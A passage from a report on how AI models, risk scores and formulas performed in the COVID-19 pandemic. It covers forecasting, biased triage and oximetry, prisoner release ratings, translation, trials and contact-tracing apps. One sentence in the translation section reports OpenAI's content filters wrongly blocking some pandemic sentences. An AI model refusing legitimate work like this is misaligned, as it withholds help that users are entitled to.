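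The researchers ran this test retrospectively, after the season had ended. They used the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, and acknowledge that this ignored differences from the data available during the season. Hospitals often report late or correct their numbers, especially around holidays. If a state first reports 60 admissions for the last week of December and later corrects this to 100, a team forecasting in real time starts from 60, while a retrospective model has the unfair advantage of starting from 100.

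In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed Google's forecasts, sorting them by how much the latest data point later changed. They found that information leakage from these revisions accounted for virtually all of the improvement.

| Later revision of the latest data point | ERA's error compared with the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | Equal |
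| 1–5% | 8% lower |
| 5–10% | 5% lower |
| 10–25% | 10% lower |
| More than 25% | 31% lower |
| All forecasts | 11% lower |

Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total difference. ERA was still ahead where revisions were modest, but there too it had data that the Hub's teams did not, so those cases can't show whether any of the gain was real. Bracher and Funk acknowledge that matching the ensemble would still have been impressive for automatically written software.

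Forecasts made in advance avoid this problem. Google began submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC in November 2025 and soon added COVID-19 and RSV. The CDC (2026) lists Google's flu model among more than 30 in a set of forecasts published in January. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that Google's forecasts consistently matched or beat the Hub ensembles for all three diseases over the 2025–26 season. This version of Google's system combined several AI-written models instead of choosing one, the same approach that made the Hub's ensemble reliable.

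The live result is much stronger evidence than the retrospective one, because nobody could have seen the later data. It is not fully independent, because Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, is a co-author of the paper and, as Google Research (2026) discloses, a consultant on the project. For RSV, there was no public leaderboard in April 2026, and Google relied on its own analysis. But the forecasts were submitted in advance to outside hubs, so other researchers can score them. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier test, accept that the system performed convincingly in real time, but add that a model's relative performance can change a lot from one season to the next.

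Forecasting a whole season remains difficult. In August 2025 the CDC expected the combined winter peak in hospital admissions for the three diseases to be within 20% of the previous year's. The CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the peak fell in that range, but the individual diseases did not behave as its experts had expected.

No one has tested an AI-written model at the start of a new pandemic. The closest case so far is RSV, for which Martinson and colleagues report that their system handled scarce data. But RSV is a familiar virus with a regular winter season, whereas forecasters in March 2020 did not know how a lockdown would affect COVID-19 or whether the virus would return. An automatic system could have produced and scored thousands of models within days, but only on the same few weeks of unreliable data that forecasters had.

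## Whether the tools put disadvantaged groups at a disadvantage

COVID-19 hit poor people and ethnic minorities hardest, with or without software. Death rates were more than twice as high in more deprived areas, and Black, Asian and minority ethnic Britons who caught the disease were up to twice as likely to die as white Britons. Leslie, Mazumder and colleagues (2021), in *Does “AI” stand for augmenting inequality in the era of covid-19 healthcare?*, cite these figures and argue that uncritical use of AI would widen the gap. They describe three ways for bias to get into a system:

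- **Discrimination in health records.** If doctors take some patients' symptoms less seriously, their notes reflect this, and a program trained on the notes learns the same habit.
- **Unrepresentative samples.** Usable electronic records come mostly from well-equipped hospitals, which often serve well-off areas. A model trained on them fits other patients less well.
- **Choices in design and use.** Developers decide what to predict and which data to include, and other people decide where to use the result. One American insurance tool used the cost of people's healthcare as a measure of how ill they were, and so misjudged the needs of millions of African Americans.

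Leslie and colleagues want developers of medical AI to check for bias at every stage, collect data on ethnicity and income so that others can compare results between groups, and give affected communities a say in which projects go ahead. They do not oppose the technology itself. Their article describes risks without measuring them. Other researchers have measured several cases from the pandemic, but most did not involve machine learning.

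### Oxygen readings

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Many risk scores, including the 4C Mortality Score, rely on its readings, although the device itself does not use machine learning.

*Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes, using data on 24,504 COVID-19 patients in a network of 186 American hospitals. The study counted patients whose true oxygen level was below 88% at least once while the oximeter showed a reassuring 92–96%.

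| Patients | Share with a low level that the oximeter missed |
|---|---|
| White | 13.0% |
| Black | 18.3% |
| Hispanic | 20.9% |
| Other groups | 19.7% |

After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the oximeter overstated Black patients' oxygen by an average of 0.93 percentage points more than white patients'. This difference is small, but the hospitals used a cut-off of 94% to decide who qualified for the drugs remdesivir and dexamethasone, so it could change the decision for patients near the cut-off. A patient with a true level of 93.5% but a reading of 94.4% would not have qualified. Among patients whose oxygen looked normal on admission, Black patients had 46% higher odds than white patients of needing treatment without the oximeter showing it.

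Patients whose need for treatment was missed waited a median of 7.3 hours for it, compared with 6.5 hours for the others. Their odds of returning to hospital within 30 days were 2.4 times as high, but they were no more likely to die. Misleading readings had a similar effect on patients of every race, but Black patients had more of them and so were worse off. The study could include only people who eventually had an arterial blood test, and those who never had one may have done worse. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence to say how much this leads to unequal outcomes.

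The error carries over into any score that uses the reading. Suppose a score adds points for oxygen saturation below 92%. A patient with a true level of 91% whose oximeter reads 92.5% gets no points, and so looks healthier than a patient with the same true level and an accurate reading. Fawzy and colleagues studied treatment decisions, not risk scores, so the size of this effect on the scores is unknown.

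A model could in theory correct oximeter readings for skin colour, but Leslie and colleagues point out that this is almost impossible if nobody records skin colour with the readings. Race is a poor substitute. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that oximeters overstated oxygen by an average of 2.60 points for Black patients and 2.47 for Asian patients, compared with 1.71 for all patients. The gap between groups grew as the readings fell, so subtracting a fixed amount for each race would give the wrong answer at many oxygen levels. It would also ignore differences in skin colour among people of the same race.

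### Who would have lost a ventilator

American triage plans for the pandemic mostly ranked patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4 and adds up the results. A low total is supposed to mean a good chance of survival, so patients with low totals come first.

*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same risk of dying in hospital, using records of 111,885 intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the results for the top priority group in a widely copied plan from Pennsylvania.

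| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stays in the top group | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Deaths within that group | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The second row shows that Black patients with top priority were less likely to die, so the score had overstated their risk, even though the plan looks nearly neutral in the first row. Part of the reason may be creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, which is higher on average in Black people than in white people whose kidneys work equally well.

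Miller and colleagues found that moving the cut-off by two points for Black patients made the odds of death equal. In a severe shortage, up to 15.6% of Black patients' stays would have fallen between the two cut-offs, and the researchers count these stays as wrongly given lower priority. The calculation uses patients from before the pandemic, so we can't infer from it how many people a plan harmed in 2020. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that two scores other than SOFA, APACHE IVa and OASIS, also predicted too many deaths, particularly among Black and Hispanic patients.

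Studies of pandemic patients gave mixed results. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients at five hospitals in the Yale system had higher odds than white patients of a score of 6 or more. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no significant link between race and priority among 1,127 patients at two other hospitals. Miller and colleagues object that the second study compared only the priorities, as in the first row of the table, and did not check who survived.

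Six hospitals around Boston scored their intensive care patients in the spring of 2020 in case ventilators ran out. The Massachusetts plan combined SOFA with an assessment of longer-term survival. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) reports that 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). This difference just reached statistical significance, but the difference between Black and white patients alone did not.

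The Boston score ranked Black and white patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78. Black patients seem to have received lower priority because they were sicker. In intensive care, 72% of Black patients had COVID-19, compared with 32% of white patients. A score can be about equally accurate for both groups and still direct ventilators away from the group that the epidemic hit hardest. People who only want to save as many lives as possible may accept this, but those who think that earlier injustice made these patients sicker, and that triage should not add to it, will object, and better data can't settle that disagreement.

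Some critics had proposed a lottery instead. Riviello and colleagues simulated one for the 244 patients who had been on ventilators, assuming that anyone denied a ventilator would die.

| Shortage | Extra deaths using the score | Extra deaths using a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ventilators | 8 | 23 |
| 140 ventilators | 76 | 88 |

In the simulation, more people died overall under the lottery than under the score, although the difference in the second row could be due to chance. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group. In the second row, the extra deaths under the score amounted to 44% of the Black patients and 29% of the others. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so they did not refuse anyone on the basis of the score.

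SOFA did much worse in a larger study. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 patients at 22 Midwestern hospitals, with the sample chosen so that about 90% of admissions had COVID-19. At the ten hospitals kept for validation, SOFA had an AUROC of 0.54. When the scores were grouped into New York's three priority categories, the AUROC was 0.51, almost the same as drawing lots.

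Adding age raised the AUROC to 0.62 but only slightly reduced the racial gap. SOFA alone predicted death in 13.6% of Black patients' episodes of life support, and SOFA with age predicted 13.4%, compared with an actual figure of 12.0%. Many states had removed age from their plans, on guidance from the federal civil rights office, to protect older people from discrimination. Without age, SOFA greatly overstated the risk for patients under 40, predicting 13% mortality when the actual rate was 5%, and Black patients tend to become critically ill at younger ages. Removing age may therefore have put Black patients at a slightly greater disadvantage.

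### Relief money for hospitals

In March 2020 the US Congress set aside $100 billion for healthcare providers, and later laws raised this to $178 billion. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* notes that the law gave the Department of Health and Human Services broad discretion over how to divide the money. The department used formulas, not machine learning. The formulas took account of a hospital's past revenue, which had the most influence, as well as its location, its patients' insurance and its number of COVID-19 patients, according to NBER (2020), an American economics research organisation.

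Revenue is a poor measure of need because it also depends on prices. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients a year, and insurers pay one $20,000 per patient and the other $12,000. A grant of 2% of revenue gives the first $400,000 and the second $240,000. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* (Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein, 2022) documents that such differences are linked to patients' race. Basing grants on revenue repeats the mistake of the insurance tool, which also used money as a stand-in for need.

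Counties with the largest shares of Black residents received more money per resident than other counties ($506 compared with $380), but too little for their greater need. Kakani and colleagues, whose study the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) summarises, compared counties that had received similar amounts. Among these, the disproportionately Black counties had more COVID-19 and hospitals in worse financial shape.

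Part of the formula worked in their favour. The department made extra "high-impact" payments to hospitals with many COVID-19 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *COVID-19 relief fund distribution fell short for hospitals treating Hispanic, underinsured* reports that without these payments, hospitals treating many Black residents would have received substantially less than others. But the payments may also have favoured wealthier hospitals. *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US* (Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 952 hospitals, the larger sums went to those with more cases, but also to academic hospitals that had more assets before the pandemic. None of these studies measured whether patients received worse care as a result.

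### Who could leave prison

On 26 March 2020, Attorney General William Barr told the federal prison service to move some older or sick prisoners to home confinement, because the virus was spreading in crowded prisons. The Marshall Project's *How Bill Barr's COVID-19 Prisoner Release Plan Could Favor White People* (2020) explains that priority went only to those with the lowest possible rating from an algorithm called PATTERN.

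PATTERN's developers used machine learning to build it. They trained it on data about people who had left federal prison, using boosted regression, which builds a prediction from many small steps, to choose and weigh factors such as age and criminal history. They then turned the result into a points sheet that prison staff filled in by hand. PATTERN predicted reoffending with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79, higher than most of the medical scores in this period achieved in new hospitals.

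According to the Criminal Law Practitioner, the Justice Department found that an early version of PATTERN gave the minimum risk rating to 7% of Black people and 21% of white people. Before the prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020, the department removed two factors that it thought worsened racial disparities, so the gap may have been different by March.

The tool's errors were much smaller than that gap. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) found that a corrected version overstated the risk of any reoffending by 2–3% for Black men in recent years and by 6–7% for Black women, relative to white people. On some measures, the corrected version understated Black people's risk of violent reoffending. A later review by the institute found that the tools for general reoffending still overpredicted risk for Black,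 Hispanic and Asian people.

A tool can produce a threefold gap at a strict cut-off without making large errors if one group has more of the factors that raise the score. Partnership on AI's *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* argues that those factors were biased, because records of minor offences partly reflect whom the police arrest. If so, PATTERN's accuracy is a weak defence, because the same bias affects the rearrests it was predicting.

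Partnership on AI also objects that PATTERN was used for a purpose it was not designed for. The tool predicts rearrest after release, mostly for lesser crimes, and its makers had not tested it on people moved home early during a pandemic. It does not account for health, so a young prisoner with diabetes and several minor convictions would not get priority. A prisoner with the minimum rating for violence could also miss out because of a higher rating for general reoffending. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* made a similar complaint about the tool's intended purpose.

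The developers had also miscoded some of their data, and correcting this changed 37 of the 60 weights and moved about one prisoner in ten to a different risk level. The ratings that staff calculated by hand differed from a computer's for more than 20% of prisoners. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* describes confusion over an unpublished policy document that sorted prisoners into risk levels more restrictively than the public version.

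When Partnership on AI wrote, the prisons had moved 1,576 of more than 140,000 people home since the memo. Leslie and colleagues conclude that the policy made Black prisoners more likely to remain inside and be exposed to the virus. That is a reasonable inference from the ratings, but these sources give no count of the infections or deaths that a different rule would have prevented.

Only one of these four cases, PATTERN, involved machine learning. The others show that an ordinary device or formula can do the harm Leslie and colleagues feared if it measures the wrong thing. Simple rules have the advantage that outsiders can check them. Miller and colleagues could calculate the effect of SOFA cut-offs because states had published the cut-offs, whereas Epic kept the weights of its deterioration index secret.

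### Languages with little data

Machine translation is a clearer case of unrepresentative data. Translation software learns from existing text, and far more text exists in French than in Dinka, a language of South Sudan. In 2020, more than half of the languages in TICO-19, a collection of pandemic-related sentences, had no commercial translation system. Aid organisations had helped choose the languages, many of which were spoken by communities at particular risk.

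By 2026 nearly all of them had one. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on 2,100 of these sentences. They compared each translation with a human one and called a system usable if it passed a minimum score on two measures of overlap.

Every translation system handled the major world languages well. But among the languages aid groups had prioritized, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translating from English. About half had one for translating into English, which is less useful to a health ministry because it mostly needs to tell people what to do. Of the African languages, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic had usable translation in both directions.

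Translation quality sometimes fell. Google's score for translating Somali into English dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, below the minimum acceptable score of 45, then recovered to 59 in 2026. An aid agency that had checked the service in 2023 could have been relying on poor translations two years later. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some of the pandemic sentences.

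A good translation gets a low score if it uses different words from the human one, and the researchers had people check only a few languages. Several of the language models were small or older versions, and stronger ones have appeared since. But even the dedicated translation services, which usually did better than the language models on the rarer languages, mostly fell short.

### Two attempts to build fairness in

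Clalit, Israel's largest health organisation, wanted a COVID-19 risk score early in 2020, before it had enough patients with the disease to train one. Barda and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a machine learning model to predict severe respiratory infections in general, then corrected its predictions using published COVID-19 death rates, as they describe in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model when individual-level data are not available*.

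The correction came from research on fairness in algorithms, where it is called *multicalibration*. Its aim is to make predictions match reality within many overlapping groups, as well as on average:

1. Choose the groups, such as women, men and people over 70, and find the real death rate for each.
2. Compare each group's average predicted risk with its real rate.
3. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, move the predictions for everyone in that group up or down.
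4. Check all the groups again, because fixing one can upset another, and repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 5% for people over 70, but the real rate is 8%. Raising their predictions also raises the average for women, since many people over 70 are women. If the women's average was right before, it is now too high, so the procedure lowers women's predictions a little and then returns to the over-70s.

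On the COVID-19 cases Clalit later accumulated, the model had an AUROC of 0.943 and was much better calibrated than before the correction. A cut-off of 5% risk marked 15% of patients as high-risk, including 88% of those who died. Some of that success was easy to achieve, because age alone separates most survivors from those who die of COVID-19.

The procedure can correct predictions only for groups whose real death rates are known. Death rates from other countries, broken down by age or sex, could not show whether the model was wrong for Arab Israelis or ultra-Orthodox Jews. Clalit showed that a model can be calibrated within subgroups in the first months of an epidemic, but protecting minorities this way would require local outcome data for each group. QCovid instead used ethnicity and deprivation as predictors.

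Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no national register of household incomes. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers surveyed some phone users about their living standards, trained a model to recognise poverty from patterns of phone use, and applied it to other subscribers. The government then used the results to decide who would receive money by phone.

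The main risk was *exclusion error*, leaving out someone poor enough to qualify. The phone method made 4–21% fewer of these errors than the options Togo's government had considered for choosing recipients by area. If choosing by area had missed 500 of every 1,000 people poor enough to qualify, the phone method would have missed between 395 and 480. It would have made 9–35% more exclusion errors than methods using a complete register of households, but Togo had no such register.

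Aiken and colleagues also compared errors between groups and found no consistent sign that the phone method treated women or particular ethnic groups worse than the alternatives did. But people without a phone could not benefit, however accurate the model was. *Equity should be fundamental to the emergence of innovation* (Gallifant, Nakayama and colleagues, 2023) gives insulin as a similar example. It works for everyone with the relevant illness, yet people still die because they can't get it regularly.

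### Would people have decided more fairly?

Hospitals that dropped a biased score would go back to relying on doctors, who may be more biased than the score. Leslie and colleagues partly support this argument, since they describe clinicians' prejudice against Black and LGBT patients as well established. Doctors are also harder to audit, because they can't be tested on as many cases as a score can. Miller and colleagues ran SOFA on the records of 95,549 patients.

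A change of method in Boston allows a small, accidental comparison. At first, nurses rated patients' other illnesses from their medical records. Campaigners objected that this would count against Black patients, who have more of these illnesses on average, so from 28 April 2020 senior doctors judged each patient's life expectancy instead.

| Who got the worst rating for long-term survival | Black patients | White patients |
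|---|---|---|
| Nurses' rating of illnesses in the records | 3 of 35 (9%) | 14 of 129 (11%) |
| Doctors' judgement of life expectancy | 9 of 44 (20%) | 26 of 169 (15%) |

The change did not visibly help Black patients. But the numbers are far too small to conclude that it hurt them, and the two rows cover different patients.

A proper test would use the same patients for both methods, at a time when the hospital can still treat everyone:

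1. Doctors rank the patients by their chance of survival, without seeing the score.
2. A computer calculates the score and hides it.
3. Every patient gets full care.
4. Researchers work out whom each method would have refused, and how many of those patients survived, separately for each group.

Full care matters because denying a patient care can cause the predicted death. The last step requires thousands of patients, since even six hospitals together had only 79 Black patients with complete scores. Hospitals would then need a second experiment, in which doctors see the score for only some patients. Leslie and colleagues warn that doctors may trust a faulty recommendation too much, or reject one that correctly adjusts for skin tone because it conflicts with their expectations.

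Until someone runs such tests, the argument is partly about who has the burden of proof. Gallifant and colleagues accept that no algorithm works equally well for everyone, but they think that people who resist anti-discrimination rules for the sake of innovation must justify the harm that could follow. It is fair to ask the same of people who would rather rely on doctors. Both algorithms and doctors should also be compared with a lottery, because the New York categories did hardly better than one in Hermsen's study.

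## Whether testing and oversight can keep pace with an epidemic

Every position on speed rests on an assumption about how long proper checks take. For drugs, Britain's RECOVERY trial gives a fairly precise figure. Its organisers at Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. They announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, and on 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined, that the cheap steroid dexamethasone did.

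### How RECOVERY saved time

The organisers of RECOVERY had a head start because the trial grew out of earlier efforts to start treatment trials in China. *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser* (Fraser, 2025) describes a meeting of Oxford's senior medical scientists on 30 January at which Peter Horby, who went on to lead RECOVERY with Martin Landray, reported on those efforts.

Horby and Landray reduced the paperwork but still randomised patients. A doctor entered a few details on a website, which assigned a treatment at random from those suitable for the patient. Staff filled in one short follow-up form when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days, and much of the remaining data came from NHS records. The trial had no placebo, which mattered little because the main outcome was death. Several drugs shared one comparison group, the arrangement London and Kimmelman favoured.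 Patients or their representatives still gave consent, and an independent committee monitored the results.

Britain's chief medical officers also backed the RECOVERY trial, asking hospitals to enrol patients in the national trials and discouraging doctors from prescribing unproven drugs outside them. By mid-June, RECOVERY had more than 11,000 patients at about 175 hospitals. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care. The hydroxychloroquine comparison had 4,716 patients, far more than a typical early COVID-19 trial planned to enrol.

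### What carries over to software

Checking a risk score's accuracy can be quick because nobody has to receive an unproven treatment. The ISARIC4C researchers tested their 4C Mortality Score on 22,361 patients admitted to hospital by the end of June 2020 and published it in September, too late for Britain's first wave but in time for the second. Oxford's CURIAL team did not put its tool into live use until February 2021.

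Finding out whether a score saves lives is harder. Most of RECOVERY's methods would still work, since a computer can randomly choose which patients' scores to display, several scores can share a comparison group, and NHS records show who died. But a score can help patients only if it changes what doctors do, so it would probably reduce deaths less than a good drug would. For a 90% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 20%, a trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group, compared with about 39,000 for a fall from 25% to 24%.

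Doctors can also blur the comparison. If they see scores for half the patients on a ward, they may start treating the other half differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards, but patients on the same ward get similar care, so each one adds less information. The number of patients needed rises by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 50 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many people. Software can also change during a trial if the vendor updates it, whereas dexamethasone stays the same.

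A trial could reasonably measure an outcome closer to the decision, such as time to treatment or length of stay, as NYU Langone's did. The bigger obstacle in 2020 was probably organisation. RECOVERY's leaders chose a handful of drugs for the whole country to test, whereas hospitals and developers each picked their own software.

### The national image collections

Programs that read chest scans could all be tested on one large set of images that their developers had never seen. NHSX, the unit then in charge of digital policy for England's health service, began building such a set in the spring of 2020 with the British Society of Thoracic Imaging, an NHS hospital trust and the company Faculty. The National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database grew to tens of thousands of images from more than 20 hospital trusts. Its organisers released one part for training models and held back another for testing.

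The United States followed in August 2020 with the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, which the National Institutes of Health funded and three professional societies ran. It eventually held more than 100,000 imaging studies and also set some aside for independent tests.

Testing on held-back images from many hospitals would have exposed several of the faults that Roberts and colleagues found, such as duplicated scans and the use of toddlers as comparison patients. But the British collection was still taking shape as the first wave subsided, and the American one did not yet exist. Neither produced a ranking of scan-reading programs that a hospital could have used in the winter of 2020–21, by which time hospitals had less need for such programs.

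The Alan Turing Institute's account of the pandemic, published in June 2021 after a series of workshops, helps to explain the delay. Data scientists complained most about the difficulty of getting health data and about datasets that did not follow common standards. They also worried that the data represented some groups poorly and that researchers were not communicating well with each other or with policymakers. These were participants' impressions, but they are consistent with the record of small and borrowed datasets.

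Fear of breaking the rules on data sharing was one barrier that officials could lower quickly. *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould* (Gould, 2025) describes how Gould, who ran NHSX, brokered a joint statement with England's National Data Guardian and the Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator, around the end of March 2020. It assured health professionals that they would not face sanctions if they used common sense when sharing patient data. Gould considers this one of the most useful things he did in the pandemic, though hospitals' records still lacked a common format.

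### Ethics at speed: the NHS contact-tracing app

The best-documented attempt at fast ethical oversight involved the NHS COVID-19 app, which was mostly not machine learning. The app used Bluetooth signals to estimate how close two phones had been and for how long, and warned people who had been near an infected user. Fraser's team at Oxford had proposed a risk score that would account for the infected person's likely infectiousness and whether the contact was indoors, and would learn from results as they came in over the first few weeks. After consulting Public Health England, officials instead chose the rule that human contact tracers used, two metres for 15 minutes.

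The app is still a good test of whether ethics can keep up with an epidemic. The government built it in a hurry, appointed an ethics board within weeks and consulted several regulators. A public inquiry later took signed evidence from the people involved, and no hospital risk score is as well documented.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Oxford researchers present the idea to NHSX |
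| By 25 March | An Ethics Advisory Board is in place |
| 10 April | Apple and Google announce their own system |
| Early May | The first version goes on trial on the Isle of Wight |
| 18 June | The government switches to the Apple and Google system |
| 24 September | The second version launches in England and Wales |

Jonathan Montgomery of University College London chaired the board, which was there to provide independent challenge. In April it wrote to the health secretary with six conditions:

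- **Value:** there must be good reason to believe that the app will benefit its users and society.
- **Impact:** the app must work, and evidence must show that it does.
- **Security and privacy:** it should collect as little data as possible and protect what it collects.
- **Accountability:** someone must answer for decisions about the app.
- **Transparency:** the public should be able to see how it works and what happens to the data.
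- **Control:** users should have a say over their own data.

NHSX met some of these conditions quickly, publishing all the code for the first version in May. Other checks came only just in time or slightly late. The Information Commissioner's Office set out its expectations on 1 May, and the National Cyber Security Centre's technical director described the security design on 3 May, a day before the trial began. The Equality and Human Rights Commission wrote to Gould on 7 May, after the trial had started, and got a reply on 24 May.

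Evidence took much longer to arrive. NHSX's evaluation of the Isle of Wight trial is dated April 2021, seven months after the second version of the app was released to everyone. The trial was also hard to interpret, because many of the people who reported symptoms through the app may not have had COVID-19. More than 54,000 people, 38% of the island's population, downloaded it. Over about three weeks, 1,524 of them reported symptoms and 1,188 people received a warning. In the same period, human contact tracers handled 160 cases and asked 163 people to isolate, about a seventh of the number the app warned.

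Infections on the island fell sharply. Fraser considers this consistent with a large benefit from the whole programme, which combined the app with testing and human contact tracers. Gould accepts that the fall was statistically significant but thinks nobody can know whether the app caused it. Gould also recalls sharing the app's data with the technical teams, whereas Fraser, who advised the project, believes that no member of the app team had access to it.

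The government disbanded the board after the switch in June, so the board did not oversee the version that millions of people later used. It had never had the power to stop the project, which was the weakness that Gunkel's comment about self-regulation pointed to. Some of its influence can no longer be traced, because Gould could not find minutes of a meeting on 25 March with two other ethics and data bodies or recall what they had discussed.

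### Why the design changed

The first version sent records of contacts to a central government server, while the second kept them on people's phones. Cave and colleagues present this as a conflict of values. Public health officials wanted a central dataset partly so that they could use machine learning to predict the spread of disease, while legal and security experts objected on privacy grounds.

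Gould's evidence suggests that the choice rested on repeated field tests rather than on the conflict, and that privacy was "secondary to the technical performance". In the government's figures from June 2020, the first version detected 75% of nearby Android phones but 4% of iPhones, while the Apple and Google system detected 99% of both. The new system was worse at judging distance. A document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) records that officials recommended the switch on 15 June and wanted to help the companies measure distance and duration better. Computer Weekly's *iPhone issues see UK government dump centralised model for Covid-19 contact-tracing app* (2020) also gave technical reasons for the switch.

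The detection figures support Gould's technical explanation, though he had run the first project and may have found that explanation more comfortable than admitting that critics had been right. Privacy still mattered indirectly, because Apple and Google allowed only decentralised apps to use their system, and their rules affected the design more than the government's own ethics board did.

The more private design also had a drawback. Privacy concerns ruled out recording whether a contact took place indoors, although the project's engineers had shown that phones could detect this. Fraser argues that officials missed a chance to test and improve the two-metre rule, with "substantial added health impacts and economic cost". He proposed the alternative himself, and because nobody tried it, the size of these effects is unknown.

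### Did trust bring users?

Supporters of fast ethics argue that ethical safeguards build trust, which persuades people to use a tool. Uptake matters a great deal for a contact-tracing app because both people in a contact need to have it. If a share *u* of the population uses the app and users are spread evenly, it covers *u*² of all contacts.

| Place or scenario | People using the app | Contacts covered |
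|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, late 2020 | 28% | 8% |
| Isle of Wight, May 2020 (downloads) | 38% | 14% |
| Level needed to control the epidemic in Fraser's simulations | 56% | 31% |
| Singapore, January 2021 | Nearly 80% | About 64% |

Fraser's simulations, which assumed that people also kept some distance from each other, showed fewer deaths even when far fewer people used the app. Results from the real app also suggest that it helped. His team, which had proposed the app, estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that it had prevented about 284,000 cases by the end of 2020, based on the number and accuracy of its warnings. When the team compared areas with higher and lower uptake, the estimate was 594,000. The second figure may include cases prevented because people who installed the app were more cautious, although the researchers tried to adjust for such differences.

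These figures do not show that ethical safeguards increased uptake. On the Isle of Wight, 38% of people downloaded the less private version, during a public argument about privacy. The more private version reached 28% nationally. The comparison is unfair to the second version, because the island trial was heavily promoted and the national figure counts active users, not downloads. Ishmaev and colleagues report that across Europe the narrow, decentralised apps had notably better uptake than others. But those apps also had technical support from Apple and Google, so they may have been more popular because they worked.

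Singapore reached high uptake in a different way. *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020) describes the country's app, TraceTogether, as the first national Bluetooth tracing system. Ministers had said the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. In February parliament passed a law limiting police use to serious crimes.

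By the time of the disclosure, nearly 80% of residents had the app or a wearable token that did the same job. Many had joined after the government announced that people would need one or the other to enter places such as shops and workplaces. A government can therefore get high uptake without earning trust if it makes a tool hard to avoid. Ishmaev and colleagues had warned in general terms about *function creep*, in which data collected for one purpose is later used for another, and about voluntary tools becoming compulsory in practice.

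The ethical case for keeping such promises does not depend on uptake. A person who joined TraceTogether because of the minister's assurance was misled even if the app prevented many infections. Where an app really is voluntary, distrust probably reduces uptake. *COVID-19 digital proximity-tracing applications* (Lokshina and Lanting, 2026) compared several countries and concluded that worries about privacy, security and trust significantly affected adoption. It also found that the apps had little effect on transmission, partly because health services had not integrated them well.

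Uptake is not enough if people cannot act on a warning. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (November 2026) found that people asked to isolate had received too little financial and practical support, and that digitally excluded groups had trouble using the apps. A cleaner who loses a week's pay after a warning has a good reason to ignore the next one, however well the app protects her data. Gould accepts that any smartphone app leaves some people out. When NHSX later built a pass to show vaccination status, it launched the paper version first.

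### What has to exist beforehand

RECOVERY could use the NHS's existing hospital staff, patient records and research network. People who worked with less familiar kinds of data had to negotiate for access to it. *Non-traditional data in pandemic preparedness and response* (Mazzoli, Varela-Lasheras and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European researchers and research groups who had modelled COVID-19. Most had used "non-traditional" data, meaning data originally collected for another purpose, such as the movements of mobile phones.

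About two-thirds of the datasets respondents used had at least one access problem. Only 55% of the non-traditional datasets were public or available through a government agreement, compared with more than 83% of the traditional ones. Just one respondent in ten could use all the data they needed. The sample is small, and it may understate the problem because it consists of people who managed to build models.

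At a workshop in Brussels in 2024, about 50 researchers, officials and company representatives worked out what to do about it. Mazzoli and colleagues turned the discussion into ten proposals, several of which would directly shorten the first weeks of an epidemic:

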